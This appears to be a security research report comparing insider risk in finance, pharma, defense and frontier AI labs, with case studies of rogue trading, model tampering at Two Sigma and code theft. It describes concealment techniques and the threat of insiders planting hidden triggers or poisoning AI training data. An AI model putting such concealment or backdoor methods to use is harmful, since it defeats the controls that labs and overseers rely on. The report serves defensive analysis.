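# Insider risk in finance, pharmaceuticals and defense contracting compared with frontier AI labs

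## What insiders are and what the four sectors protect

Insider risk is the risk that people whom an organization trusts with its money, systems or secrets will use that trust to harm it. Every large employer faces some insider risk, but it is greatest where one employee can copy, spend or damage something very valuable. Four kinds of company are in that position: banks and trading firms, drug companies, defense contractors, and frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first three have dealt with disloyal and careless staff for decades. Frontier AI labs are much younger, and people who think about their security tend to compare them with other sectors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likens the threats to AI labs to those facing defense contractors and operators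 of critical infrastructure. Whether that comparison holds depends on what each sector protects and which insiders can reach it.

### Insiders and three kinds of harm

For comparing cases, the useful definition of an insider is a person with authorized access to an organization who uses that access to harm it, deliberately or not. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition that covers anyone who has or once had authorized access or inside knowledge, including a repair worker with a badge. Nearly everyone at a company is an insider by this definition, and most are harmless, so CISA reserves "insider threat" for the possibility that an insider does harm. *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security by Martin and Mercer (2025), defines a human insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving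 in potentially harmful ways. "Betrays" is a poor fit for one of CISA's own examples, an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor, but Martin and Mercer accommodate such people by treating intent as a matter of degree.

Insiders do three kinds of harm. They take information out, as when a scientist forwards test results to a private email account. They misuse their authority without removing any information, such as when a trader risks the bank's capital on unapproved positions. Or they alter systems, for instance by deleting code or planting a flaw in it.

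This split follows a typology from CERT, the insider-threat research group at Carnegie Mellon University, with one change. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) divides malicious insider activity into fraud, theft of information, and sabotage, and CERT kept much the same division in a later book that draws on more than 700 insider cybercrimes. This report replaces "fraud" with "misuse of authority" because a trader who hides a position may never pocket any of the money. CERT's researchers had earlier sorted their cases by sector, and they added the sorting by type of act because they thought the field needed it. Sorting by act is also useful in any comparison of industries, since most of the differences between a bank's rogue trader and a drug company's document thief will come from what they did rather than from their industry.

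All three harms can happen at a frontier AI lab, though people discuss theft most. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), people inside an AI company could also use its advanced internal models for bioweapons development or large-scale cyberattacks without stealing anything. A US intelligence research program studied hidden triggers, which are inputs that switch on behavior the developer never intended. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that staff with legitimate credentials can also alter systems by planting such triggers or poisoning training data, without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. The report's example of sabotage is thinly sourced, relying on a Chinese news report, relayed by Reuters, that an intern had allegedly disrupted model training by manipulating code.

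### What each sector protects

Banks and trading firms are more concerned with protecting money than information. The main danger is that a trader will abuse the authority to commit the firm's capital, and traders who also know how their colleagues confirm and record trades are best placed to do so. Banks respond with segregation of duties, dividing tasks so that nobody can both carry out a transaction and approve or record it. They also hold secrets, such as pricing models, clients' pending orders and the software that places trades in fractions of a second. The programmers who maintain that software have to be able to read it.

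Drug companies protect research and manufacturing secrets, including candidate molecules, antibody sequences, test data and the exact conditions under which living cells produce a protein drug in quantity. Some of this becomes public on a schedule, because a company must disclose an invention to patent it. The work before the patent filing stays secret, and so does much of the manufacturing know-how, which can matter for as long as the drug is on sale. Bench scientists and process engineers use this information every day, and outside firms that run tests or manufacture ingredients see some of it too.

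A defense contractor often guards information that belongs partly to its government. Some of it is classified, and only staff with a security clearance and a need for the particular document may see it. Much more is unclassified but sensitive, such as drawings, manufacturing specifications and software whose export the government restricts. A few contractors sell hacking tools, including zero-day exploits, which use a flaw unknown to the software's maker and lose much of their value once the maker fixes it. Engineers, program managers and document-system administrators can each access some of this material. When a contractor's secrets leak, the armed forces that rely on its equipment may suffer more than the company does.

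Frontier AI labs protect, above all, model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They also protect source code, training methods and the design of the computing systems they train on. When a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026, the stolen secrets were of this last kind, covering chips, networking hardware and data-center software, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, a trade-press account of work by the research organization RAND, lists five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. Each setting has its own engineers, so the group of people who handle weights is not small.

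### Model weights, code and know-how

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Each unit in the network takes several incoming numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results along with a constant called a bias:

*output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b*

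The unit then applies another simple operation and passes the result to other units. The *x* values change with every input, while the *w* and *b* values stay fixed once training ends. "Model weights" usually means all the *w* and *b* values together.

A model's weights start as random numbers. Training software runs text through the network, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, but as a list of numbers that no person can simply read. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes.

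The weights matter because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of units set before training) and computing power, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). An expert might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

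Source code, unlike model weights, is text that people write. It includes the programs that train a model and the programs that run the finished model. A thief who has the code but not the weights still needs the chips, data and money for a training run.

Training methods are harder to locate, because the same method can exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it. An adversary can therefore copy a file, steal a document or strike up a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods "algorithmic insights" and defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights, raw data and public knowledge. One example in the paper is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of tuning a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone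 who stole the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on, but would still have needed the computing power, data and engineers to train one.

A lab can't protect the know-how in people's heads by securing its servers. RAND notes that an engineer could leave with a model's architecture memorized, and that many people need to know it. Some methods are even easier to remember. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 said that a major idea could leak through a casual conversation at a party. The workshop had only 20 participants and collected judgments, not incidents, but the claim is plausible because a good idea can sometimes be explained in a sentence.

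### Trade secrets and the Economic Espionage Act

Criminal law protects only some of what a company marks confidential. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a trade secret as financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any form, that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. Trading software, a drug formula, an aircraft design and a set of model weights can all qualify. A rival may lawfully work out the secret independently or by taking apart a product.

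Courts have accepted ordinary precautions as reasonable measures, including confidentiality agreements, document labels, locked rooms and limits on access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). In a case about Goodyear's tire-assembly machines, an appeals court said that a company does not have to withhold from its employees information they need for their work. A lab that lets many researchers read its code does not lose trade secret protection for that reason alone.

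The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two main offenses. Section 1832 covers theft for commercial benefit, and section 1831 covers theft that benefits a foreign government.

| | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets | Section 1831: economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
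| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will follow | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | A product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum for an individual | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Approval for charges | None from senior officials | Senior Justice Department officials |

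Either fine can go higher, to twice the gain or loss from the offense. Congress broadened the commerce requirement to its present wording in 2012. For a foreign company to count as a beneficiary under section 1831, prosecutors have to tie it to a government that owns, controls or sponsors it. The two offenses can cover the same conduct, and the jury in the Google case convicted the engineer on seven counts under each section.

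The Act punishes a person who alters or destroys a trade secret as well as one who copies it, so it covers some sabotage. It does not cover a trader who hides losses and takes no secret. It is harder to apply to what an insider remembers. The Justice Department has argued that memorizing a trade secret can amount to theft, but it accepts that the Act does not apply to people who use skills and knowledge they developed lawfully. Since 2016, owners of trade secrets have also been able to sue in federal court, but the U.S. Code does not let a judge in such a suit bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows.

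### Which cases come to light

Martin and Mercer, writing about AI systems that harm the organizations using them, note that few cases are known because someone has to discover a case, recognize it as an insider incident and then publicize it. Cases involving human insiders become known in the same way, and the chance that they do varies by sector and by kind of harm.

Some kinds of insider harm are easier to discover than others. Hidden trading losses eventually surface because the bank must pay its counterparties, but the owner of a copied file may never notice the theft, since the original is still there. Thefts from frontier AI labs can also take years to reach a verdict. In the Google case, the copying began around May 2022 and the verdict came in January 2026, so even a theft that a lab detected last year could be a long way from reaching court.

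Prosecutors then choose which cases to bring. Espionage charges need approval from senior officials, and the Justice Department's manual says that tangible evidence of copying helps to answer the defense that "great minds think alike." Where the evidence is unclear, it advises companies that a civil suit may be the better course. Court records therefore probably overrepresent people who downloaded files relative to those who left with the same knowledge in their heads. Employers also influence which cases become public. A company that finds a thief can avoid a trial, bad publicity and questions from customers by dismissing him, recovering its files and reaching a private settlement that outsiders cannot count.

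Whether model weights have been stolen depends partly on the definition of theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. It was referring to models from Meta and the French company Mistral, which leaked after the developers had shared copies with outsiders. Both statements can be true if a leak by a trusted recipient does not count as theft, but under CISA's definition a trusted recipient can be an insider.

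Known cases can show what access a person had, how they used it and which control failed, but not how often such cases occur. A sector with more convictions may just have better investigators.

### Four features to test

Four features might set frontier AI labs apart. One is job mobility, meaning how soon someone who knows a company's secrets can start work for a rival. Axios reported, for example, that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. But traders and drug researchers change employers too, so the open questions are whether people in the AI industry face fewer obstacles to moving, and whether the known thieves were moving to a competitor at all.

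Portability is how much of a secret's value one person can carry off and use. At AI labs, model weights are large files but are usable almost immediately, while a training method may fit in a sentence but be useless without a large computing cluster.

Breadth of access concerns how many people can open the secret and whether their work requires it. RAND believes most uses of weights do not require the ability to read the whole file, so a lab could narrow access without stopping work. The architecture is harder to confine because many researchers and engineers need to know it.

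Finally, the make-up of the workforce covers how young and how international the staff are and how carefully the employer vets them. *AI Security Priorities* describes the commercial background checks at most technology companies as insufficient for the threats that AI companies face. Better checks may have limited effect, because Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned harmful only after they had joined. Convictions under section 1831 cannot show that foreign-born employees are more likely to steal, because the offense requires a foreign beneficiary.

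## Société Générale, 2008: losses hidden by a trader

Rogue trading means taking market positions without authority and hiding them from the employer. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet about €49 billion on a rise in European share prices. The bank closed the bet within three days and was left with a loss of €4.9 billion. Kerviel misused the trading authority that came with his job. He copied no secrets, and the bank's investigators found no sign that he had embezzled money. His case is therefore a useful comparison for AI lab staff who could alter a model, or use a great deal of computing power, without removing anything from the lab.

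The most detailed account is *Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors. They used trading records, emails and recorded phone calls, and listed the bank's failures at length. But they could not question Kerviel's former manager, or ask the assistant who entered many of his trades about possible collusion. The bank also had an interest in appearing deceived rather than complicit.

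### From €10 million to €49 billion

A bank's front office trades, its middle office records the trades and runs the first checks on them, and its back office settles them with outside parties. Kerviel had worked on the support side and knew its checks well, according to the bank's first public account, as summarized in Next Finance's *French bank Societe Generale*. He then became a trader in turbo warrants, which let clients make a leveraged bet on a share or an index. When the bank sold a warrant, it also bought or sold the underlying asset to limit its losses from price moves. Kerviel's job was to keep the two sides matched and earn a small margin.

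Kerviel's first manager tolerated bets that he opened and closed within a day, although they had nothing to do with his job. In July 2005 the manager caught him holding about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight and reprimanded him informally, but missed the fake trades that Kerviel had entered to disguise the position. By August 2006 his hidden share positions had reached about €140 million.

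The manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the desk without one until April. By the end of March, Kerviel had bet more than €5 billion on a fall in the German stock market, and in July the bet passed €30 billion. He closed it, built another of similar size in the autumn, and closed that too. At the end of the year he was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet on a rise, but prices fell. The bank lost €6.4 billion on this last position, about 13% of its face value, and the hidden profit reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

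The trader declared only a small part of his €1.5 billion profit, because no one in his job could have earned that much honestly and declaring it all would have exposed him. His official earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, and €25 million of the 2007 figure supposedly came from a strategy that, by the inspectors' calculation, had earned him about €3 million. His pay depended on these figures. He received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*.

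### How fake trades hid real ones

Most of Kerviel's hidden positions were in index futures. A DAX future is a contract on the main German share index, and it gains or loses €25 for every point the index moves. With the index at 7,500 points, one contract represents €187,500 of shares, and 1,000 represent €187.5 million. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts is "long" and loses money if the index falls. A 5% fall is 375 points, which costs 375 × €25 × 1,000, or about €9.4 million. The trader might also enter a fictitious sale of 1,000 contracts in the bank's system.

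| | Real purchase | Fake sale | What the bank's risk system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Value at 7,500 points | +€187.5 million | −€187.5 million | 0 |
| Result after a 5% fall | −€9.4 million | +€9.4 million | 0 |

The bank limited the net position of Kerviel's whole desk to €125 million. The real purchase in the example would breach that limit by itself, but the fake sale brings the net position to zero. The gross position, which adds purchases and sales together, would be €375 million. Net limits made sense for such a desk because its legitimate business consisted of large positions that offset each other, and a tight gross limit would have interfered with honest hedging. But Kerviel's last position was almost 400 times the net limit, so even a very generous gross limit would have exposed him.

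A fake trade can't stay in the books for long, because the back office will eventually ask the other party to confirm or pay. Kerviel delayed these checks in several ways. He gave many fake trades a start date weeks away, since banks customarily confirm such trades only a few days before they start. He entered others against ClickOptions, a subsidiary with which the bank reconciled its books only once a month. For others, he left the other party as "pending", which kept the trade in the system that calculated risk but out of the back office and the accounts. Before a check was due, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 fake trades of this kind.

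Once he had closed a bet, its profit was fixed, so he needed a fake loss of the same size, which he created by recording pairs of trades at prices far from the market. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at €63 each and a sale of the same number at €53. This produced a loss of €22.7 million and left no open position. The inspectors found 115 such trades. At least nine times he also used accounting entries meant for correcting errors in the bank's valuation models. Only trading assistants were supposed to make these entries, but the software did not stop traders from making them, and the bank checked the entries only at the end of the month. The largest entry, on 10 January 2008, hid almost €1.5 billion.

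The inspectors found no case of Kerviel using a colleague's login without that person's knowledge. When colleagues asked about a trade he lied, and on seven occasions he supported the lie with a forged email. An assistant in the middle office, who did not report to Kerviel and was supposed to check his trades, entered almost 15% of the fake ones. On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent him a message whose subject line contained Kerviel's initials and the figure €1,464,129,513, close to the hidden profit. The inspectors took this as a sign of collusion and left it to the courts to confirm.

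### Seventy-four alerts

Staff noticed many times that something was wrong. The inspectors found 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked and 10 with no established link. In May 2007 the middle office queried a trade that was due to end on a Saturday. In June accountants found gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's figures and its subsidiary's. In November the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's trading, and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours.

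The people who raised these alerts nearly always followed their procedures, which required them to clear up discrepancies but not to test Kerviel's explanations or tell a superior, even when the sum was enormous. He would cancel the trade or offer an explanation, the discrepancy would disappear, and they would move on. Because he kept changing the type of fake trade, he often dealt with a different team, and nobody connected the alerts. The market-risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, blamed recurring problems in the computer systems.

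Kerviel's managers had more reason to ask questions. The one who took over in April 2007 had no trading experience, and the bank did little to help him. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but did not use the tools that listed each day's trades and explained each trader's profits. Two managers above him heard about anomalies in April and May 2007 and did not react. One of them raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays with him four times, and accepted his explanation that his father had died. The bank also had too few control staff for the amount of trading. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found a "mismatch" between the two, according to the trade-press article *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

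The fake trades could not hide the cash payments that real futures required. The holder of a future must put down a deposit and pay the exchange every day that the price moves the wrong way. In the example above, the bank would owe the exchange €9.4 million, and the fake sale would bring in nothing to cover it. But Société Générale paid for all its traders in one sum, and staff checked only that the sum was correct. On five occasions in the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to add more than €500 million in cash to its deposits, which had happened only once in all of 2007. The bank had set no threshold that would trigger an alert. A monthly spreadsheet did break down the cost of the deposits by trading account, but the only person who received it was an executive five levels above Kerviel and too senior to study it in detail.

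Kerviel always insisted that his superiors knew he was exceeding his limits, and they denied it. Mediapart, a French news site, described a report that cited the constant alerts of 2007 as a reason to doubt the denials. A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion, but in 2016 an appeals court cut the sum to €1 million because the bank's own failures had contributed to the loss.

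### How the bank found him

The profit Kerviel was hiding eventually exposed him. At the end of December he was concealing most of it with eight fake contracts that named ClickOptions as the other party. In early January he replaced ClickOptions with an outside broker that had no collateral agreement with the bank. This made the contracts look very risky, and the risk department queried them. Kerviel cancelled them on 9 January, and the department considered the matter closed.

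But the back office had already sent a copy of the data to the accounting department, which was calculating how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. On 15 January the accountants found the eight contracts in their copy. Kerviel could not delete them from that copy, and his explanations made no sense. He now claimed that the contracts were with a different firm, and forged an email to support this. On Saturday 19 January a colleague arranged a call to that firm, which knew nothing about them.

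Two ordinary measures worked after dozens of alerts had failed. The accountants held a record that Kerviel could not change, and somebody finally asked the other party directly instead of relying on his word.

### Barings, UBS and Macquarie

Thirteen years earlier, Nick Leeson had brought down Barings, one of London's oldest banks, from its Singapore office. He both traded futures and ran the back office that settled the trades, so he could hide his losses in an error account without having to deceive an independent checker. An internal audit warned about his dual role in 1994, but Barings did not act on it in time. The losses came to more than £800 million, and the bank collapsed in February 1995. Société Générale had separated these duties, but Kerviel got around the separation with false information, and perhaps with help from someone on the non-trading side.

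Kweku Adoboli, a trader in the London office of the Swiss bank UBS, lost about $2.3 billion in 2011, three years after the Kerviel case became widely known in the industry. Like Kerviel, he had moved from a support job to a trading desk and offset real positions with fake trades that would not settle for some time. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in 2012.

The same method still worked more than a decade later, in a much smaller case. Between 2020 and 2022, a metals trader in the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, hid his losses by recording more than 400 fake trades. Undoing his positions cost Macquarie about $58 million, and in November 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the branch about £13 million. These cases suggest that banks have less trouble designing controls than getting people to apply them with suspicion.

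### Two Sigma: models altered after approval

A recent case at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, is closer to what could happen at an AI lab, because the insider allegedly tampered with models instead of recording fake trades. The firm uses computer models to forecast securities prices and decides what to buy partly from those forecasts. Jian Wu, who joined in 2018, built some of the models.

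The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu submitted models for approval, waited until the firm had released them for use, and then secretly changed their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also allegedly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. Prosecutors say that when the firm uncovered the scheme, he made further changes to cover up the earlier ones.

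Wu allegedly did this to be paid for original work that he had not done. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), an announcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that he altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. He claimed that these models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. A firm that combines many models treats each new one as a separate opinion, so when a model and its copy both recommend a share, the firm overestimates the case for buying it. As a result, Two Sigma traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, and certain clients suffered at least $165 million in harm, which the firm repaid.

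Wu was paid about $23 million for 2022. City News Service, a Shanghai news site, reported that he drew attention to his work by boasting about his income on the social network RedNote in 2023, and that managers noticed that summer how similar several models were. The firm fired him in 2024. On 11 September 2025 prosecutors announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the SEC sued him the same day. Prosecutors described Wu, a Chinese citizen, as a fugitive. No court has tested the allegations.

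The SEC had already acted against the firm. On 16 January 2025 it announced that Two Sigma would pay $90 million in penalties to settle charges that included failing to fix known weaknesses in its models. Employees had recognized the weaknesses by March 2019, years before Wu allegedly began exploiting them. As at Barings, the firm left a known problem unfixed. It did not address the weaknesses until August 2023, so they remained open for the whole period of Wu's alleged conduct.

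### Which controls would carry over to AI labs

After these losses, banks tightened old controls and added new ones. Société Générale's inspectors named the checks that would probably have caught Kerviel, including reviews of cancelled and altered trades, trades with distant start dates and positions with a very large face value. The cases point most clearly to segregation of duties, independent confirmation, gross limits and compulsory leave, though some of these controls suit AI labs better than others.

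Segregation of duties carries over most directly to AI labs. A researcher who changes a model should not also approve the change or choose the data that will test it. The Two Sigma case shows that approval has to cover every later change as well as the first release. A lab could make a deployed model read-only for the people who built it, so any new version would need a second person's consent. This would slow down small teams that update models often, and the lab would have to decide which changes are serious enough to justify the delay.

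Independent confirmation is harder for a model because there is no counterparty to telephone. The closest equivalent is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file of weights. If any weight changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. Someone outside the research team can calculate the hash of the approved weights, store it where the researchers can't edit it, and regularly compare it with the hash of the model in use. The stored hash serves the same purpose as the accountants' copy in January 2008. The comparison would catch a change made after approval, like the ones Wu allegedly made, but not a hidden trigger an insider planted during training, because the approved file would already contain it. To guard against that, a lab has to review the training data and code, which is slower and less certain.

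Gross limits have an equivalent in computing power. If a lab checks only whether a team stays within its total chip allowance, a researcher could run an unapproved job under the name of an idle approved project, and the total would look normal. The lab would do better to record every job separately, including cancelled ones, and to take the figures from the machines rather than from the user's description. Machine records resemble the cash payments at Société Générale, since the chips do the work whatever the job is called. But somebody has to look at the figures for each person, because the bank also had cash figures and added them together.

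US bank supervisors have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave each year while someone else does their work. Kerviel had to keep cancelling and replacing fake trades, so someone else running his accounts for two weeks would probably have exposed his scheme. An AI researcher who secretly runs experiments on the lab's chips might be caught the same way, provided that the lab suspends his access and his replacement looks at the running jobs. But a trigger planted in a model's weights needs no maintenance and would remain there while its author was on leave, and after he had left the company.

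## Goldman Sachs, 2009: a programmer leaves with trading code

Kerviel and Leeson lost their banks' money without taking any secrets. Programmers at trading firms can also steal code, because their work requires them to read software that a competitor would pay a great deal for. On 5 June 2009, his last day at the American investment bank Goldman Sachs, Sergey Aleynikov copied much of the code for its high-frequency trading system, which buys and sells securities in fractions of a second. He was leaving for Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up that wanted a system of its own. The case led to two jury trials and three appeals, and it prompted Congress to rewrite part of the Economic Espionage Act.

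### Half a million lines

Aleynikov joined Goldman in May 2007 and worked mostly on infrastructure, the programs that move information through the trading system and monitor it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reported in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012) that by 2009 he earned $400,000 a year, more than any other programmer in his group of 25. Teza offered him more than $1 million. Its founder, who had run high-frequency trading at the hedge fund Citadel, told his new staff in late May that he expected a working system within six months, though a team that starts from nothing usually needs years.

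Goldman's system descended from one it had acquired in 1999 by buying another firm for about half a billion dollars. To protect the system, the bank had employees sign confidentiality agreements and barred them from emailing code to themselves. From home they could only view their office computers remotely, which kept the files inside the bank. Goldman also blocked websites where programmers store code, but it missed one in Germany. Aleynikov later told an FBI agent that he had signed up for that site because Goldman had not blocked it, according to *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), a ruling by New York's highest court.

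At about 5:20 p.m., just before his going-away party, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of compressed, encrypted code to the German site. Goldman's investigators later found two transfers, one of more than 13 megabytes and one of more than 4.5, together about the size of a few phone photographs. The transfers contained a large part of the infrastructure, some of the trading algorithms and some of the programs that connect to exchanges. One program, the Order Book Builder, arranges all the outstanding orders on an exchange so that trading software can read them. It had taken its author a year and a half to two years to write, and it could run without the rest of Goldman's system.

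Aleynikov then deleted the encryption program and the commands he had typed, and changed the date on his compression script to make it look two years old. At home he downloaded the code and copied some of it to other devices.

### How Goldman noticed, and what he said

Goldman's security staff discovered the transfers in late June, about three weeks after they happened, and traced them to Aleynikov's work computer. He had deleted the copying commands from that machine's history, but the bank's network kept a backup, which contained both the transfers and his command to erase the evidence. Like the accountants' copy that exposed Kerviel, the backup was a record the insider had not managed to change.

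The bank called the FBI. On 2 July Aleynikov flew to Chicago for meetings at Teza, carrying a laptop and a flash drive containing parts of the Goldman code. Agents arrested him at Newark airport when he returned the next day.

He agreed to talk and said he had wanted to collect open-source software to look through later. When the agent's questions showed that the FBI had seen the command history, he said he had transferred more files than he meant to. Some of the files contained open-source software, but many more contained Goldman's own code.

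He also insisted that he had not shared the bank's code with anyone. At the later state trial, though, the programmer who wrote the Order Book Builder testified that software Aleynikov had placed in Teza's online account that June had the same design as his own program, including about a dozen choices he remembered making. An analyst from the prosecutor's office found only minor differences between the two. Teza's owner denied hiring Aleynikov in the hope of getting Goldman's code, but conceded that he had offered him a far higher salary than any other programmer he employed.

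The explanation was not absurd, since programmers do reread their old work, but a person who only wants to reread open-source code has little reason to encrypt it, backdate the script and erase the record. The code would have helped Teza even if nobody there ever ran it. A Goldman witness compared having it to having the answers in the back of the book.

### Two reasons the federal conviction failed

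Federal prosecutors charged Aleynikov with three crimes in 2010. The trial judge dismissed the computer misuse charge because Goldman had authorized him to use its computer and read the code. A jury convicted him of the other two in December, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012, one day after hearing his appeal, the Second Circuit reversed both convictions. By then he had spent more than a year in prison.

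One conviction was under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen "goods" across state lines. In 1966 the same court had upheld a conviction of men who took a drug company's manufacturing instructions, photocopied them and returned the originals. Those men had carried off paper, but Aleynikov took no physical object from Goldman, and the judges held that code by itself is not a good. Prosecutors could not rely on the laptop he later took to Chicago, because the Act requires the thing transported to be the same thing that was stolen, and the code was not a good when he took it.

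The other conviction was under section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act. At the time, the section protected a trade secret only if it was related to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce between states or with other countries. The trial judge had reasoned that Goldman made the system in order to trade, and trading is commerce. The appeals judges thought this made the words "placed in" redundant, since every product on the market was produced for commerce in that sense. They read "placed in" as covering products already on the market and "produced for" as covering products still being developed for it, such as prototypes.

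Goldman's system was at neither stage. The bank never intended to sell or license it, because its profits depended on nobody else having the system. The section therefore did not protect the code. Section 1831 had no such condition, so the same upload could have been a federal crime if Aleynikov had meant to help a foreign state.

Judge Guido Calabresi joined the decision, but he found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt such conduct. He asked Congress to revisit the question.

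### Secrets a firm uses but never sells

The law firm Cooley warned clients in *Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit Narrows Scope of Federal Laws* (2012) that they could no longer seek federal prosecution under either Act when someone stole software that a firm had written for its own use. The ruling bound only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but many of the largest trading firms are in New York.

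Congress responded with the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, which became law on 28 December. In the House debate, one member said that the decision had revealed a "dangerous loophole" in the Economic Espionage Act, and another said that the stolen code could have saved Aleynikov's new employer up to $10 million and two years of programmers' time (Congressional Record, 2012). The act changed one phrase of section 1832, so that the secret must now relate to "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. The law firm Skadden (2013) explained that purely internal information now qualifies if it relates to such a product or service.

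The change matters for AI labs because a chatbot's customers buy access to the model and never receive the training code, the data-center software or, usually, the weights. Under the 2012 ruling, a defendant could have argued that these were internal systems like Goldman's, but prosecutors can now argue that they relate to a service the lab sells. Prosecutors might have more difficulty with a research tool that supports no existing or planned product, although a broad reading of "related to" would exclude few tools.

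The new wording could not apply to what Aleynikov had done in 2009, but a state law could. According to the law firm MBHB, federal prosecutors gave his computer and other evidence to the Manhattan district attorney, who charged him in September 2012. A court later ruled that the transfer was illegal and the state could not use the evidence, but the district attorney continued the prosecution.

The main charge rested on a 1967 New York law, passed in response to the photocopied drug instructions, against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. In 2015 a jury convicted Aleynikov on one count, failed to agree on a second and acquitted him on a third. The trial judge threw out the conviction because Aleynikov had never put the code on paper. An appeals court restored it in 2017, and the New York Court of Appeals unanimously upheld that decision on 3 May 2018, almost nine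 years after the arrest.

The state court's answer was compatible with the federal one because the two laws raised different questions. The federal judges had asked whether the code was a physical thing when Aleynikov took it, while the state judges asked whether he had made a physical copy. A file on a server's hard drive takes up space there. The state judges added that a person with a photographic memory who memorized the code would fall outside the law, having made no tangible copy.

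### Agrawal's printouts and Pu's losses

Eight days after Aleynikov's upload, Samarth Agrawal took trading code out of Société Générale in New York. He had recently become the trader in charge of one of the bank's two high-frequency systems, which together brought in more than $10 million a year. On 12 June 2009, a programmer instructed by Agrawal's supervisor put the code for Agrawal's system in a folder for him. The programmer mistakenly included the code for the other system, which Agrawal had no permission to see.

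Agrawal was already looking for a new job. Four days earlier he had told Tower Research Capital, a New York hedge fund, that he could help it build something very similar to his employer's system. The bank had stopped staff from copying the code to disks, but not from printing it. He pasted it into Word documents, and on Saturday 13 June he printed more than a thousand pages and took them home in a backpack, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Agrawal* (2013). In July Tower offered him more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus 20% of the profits from a copy of his own system and 10% of those from a copy of the other.

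He accepted informally in August but stayed at the bank until November to learn more and collect a bonus, and he printed hundreds more pages. After he resigned, the bank paid him to stay away from competitors for several months. During that time he gave Tower's programmers handwritten descriptions of how the bank's system worked. FBI agents arrested him on 19 April 2010, the day he was due to start at Tower, and found thousands of carefully filed pages in his apartment.

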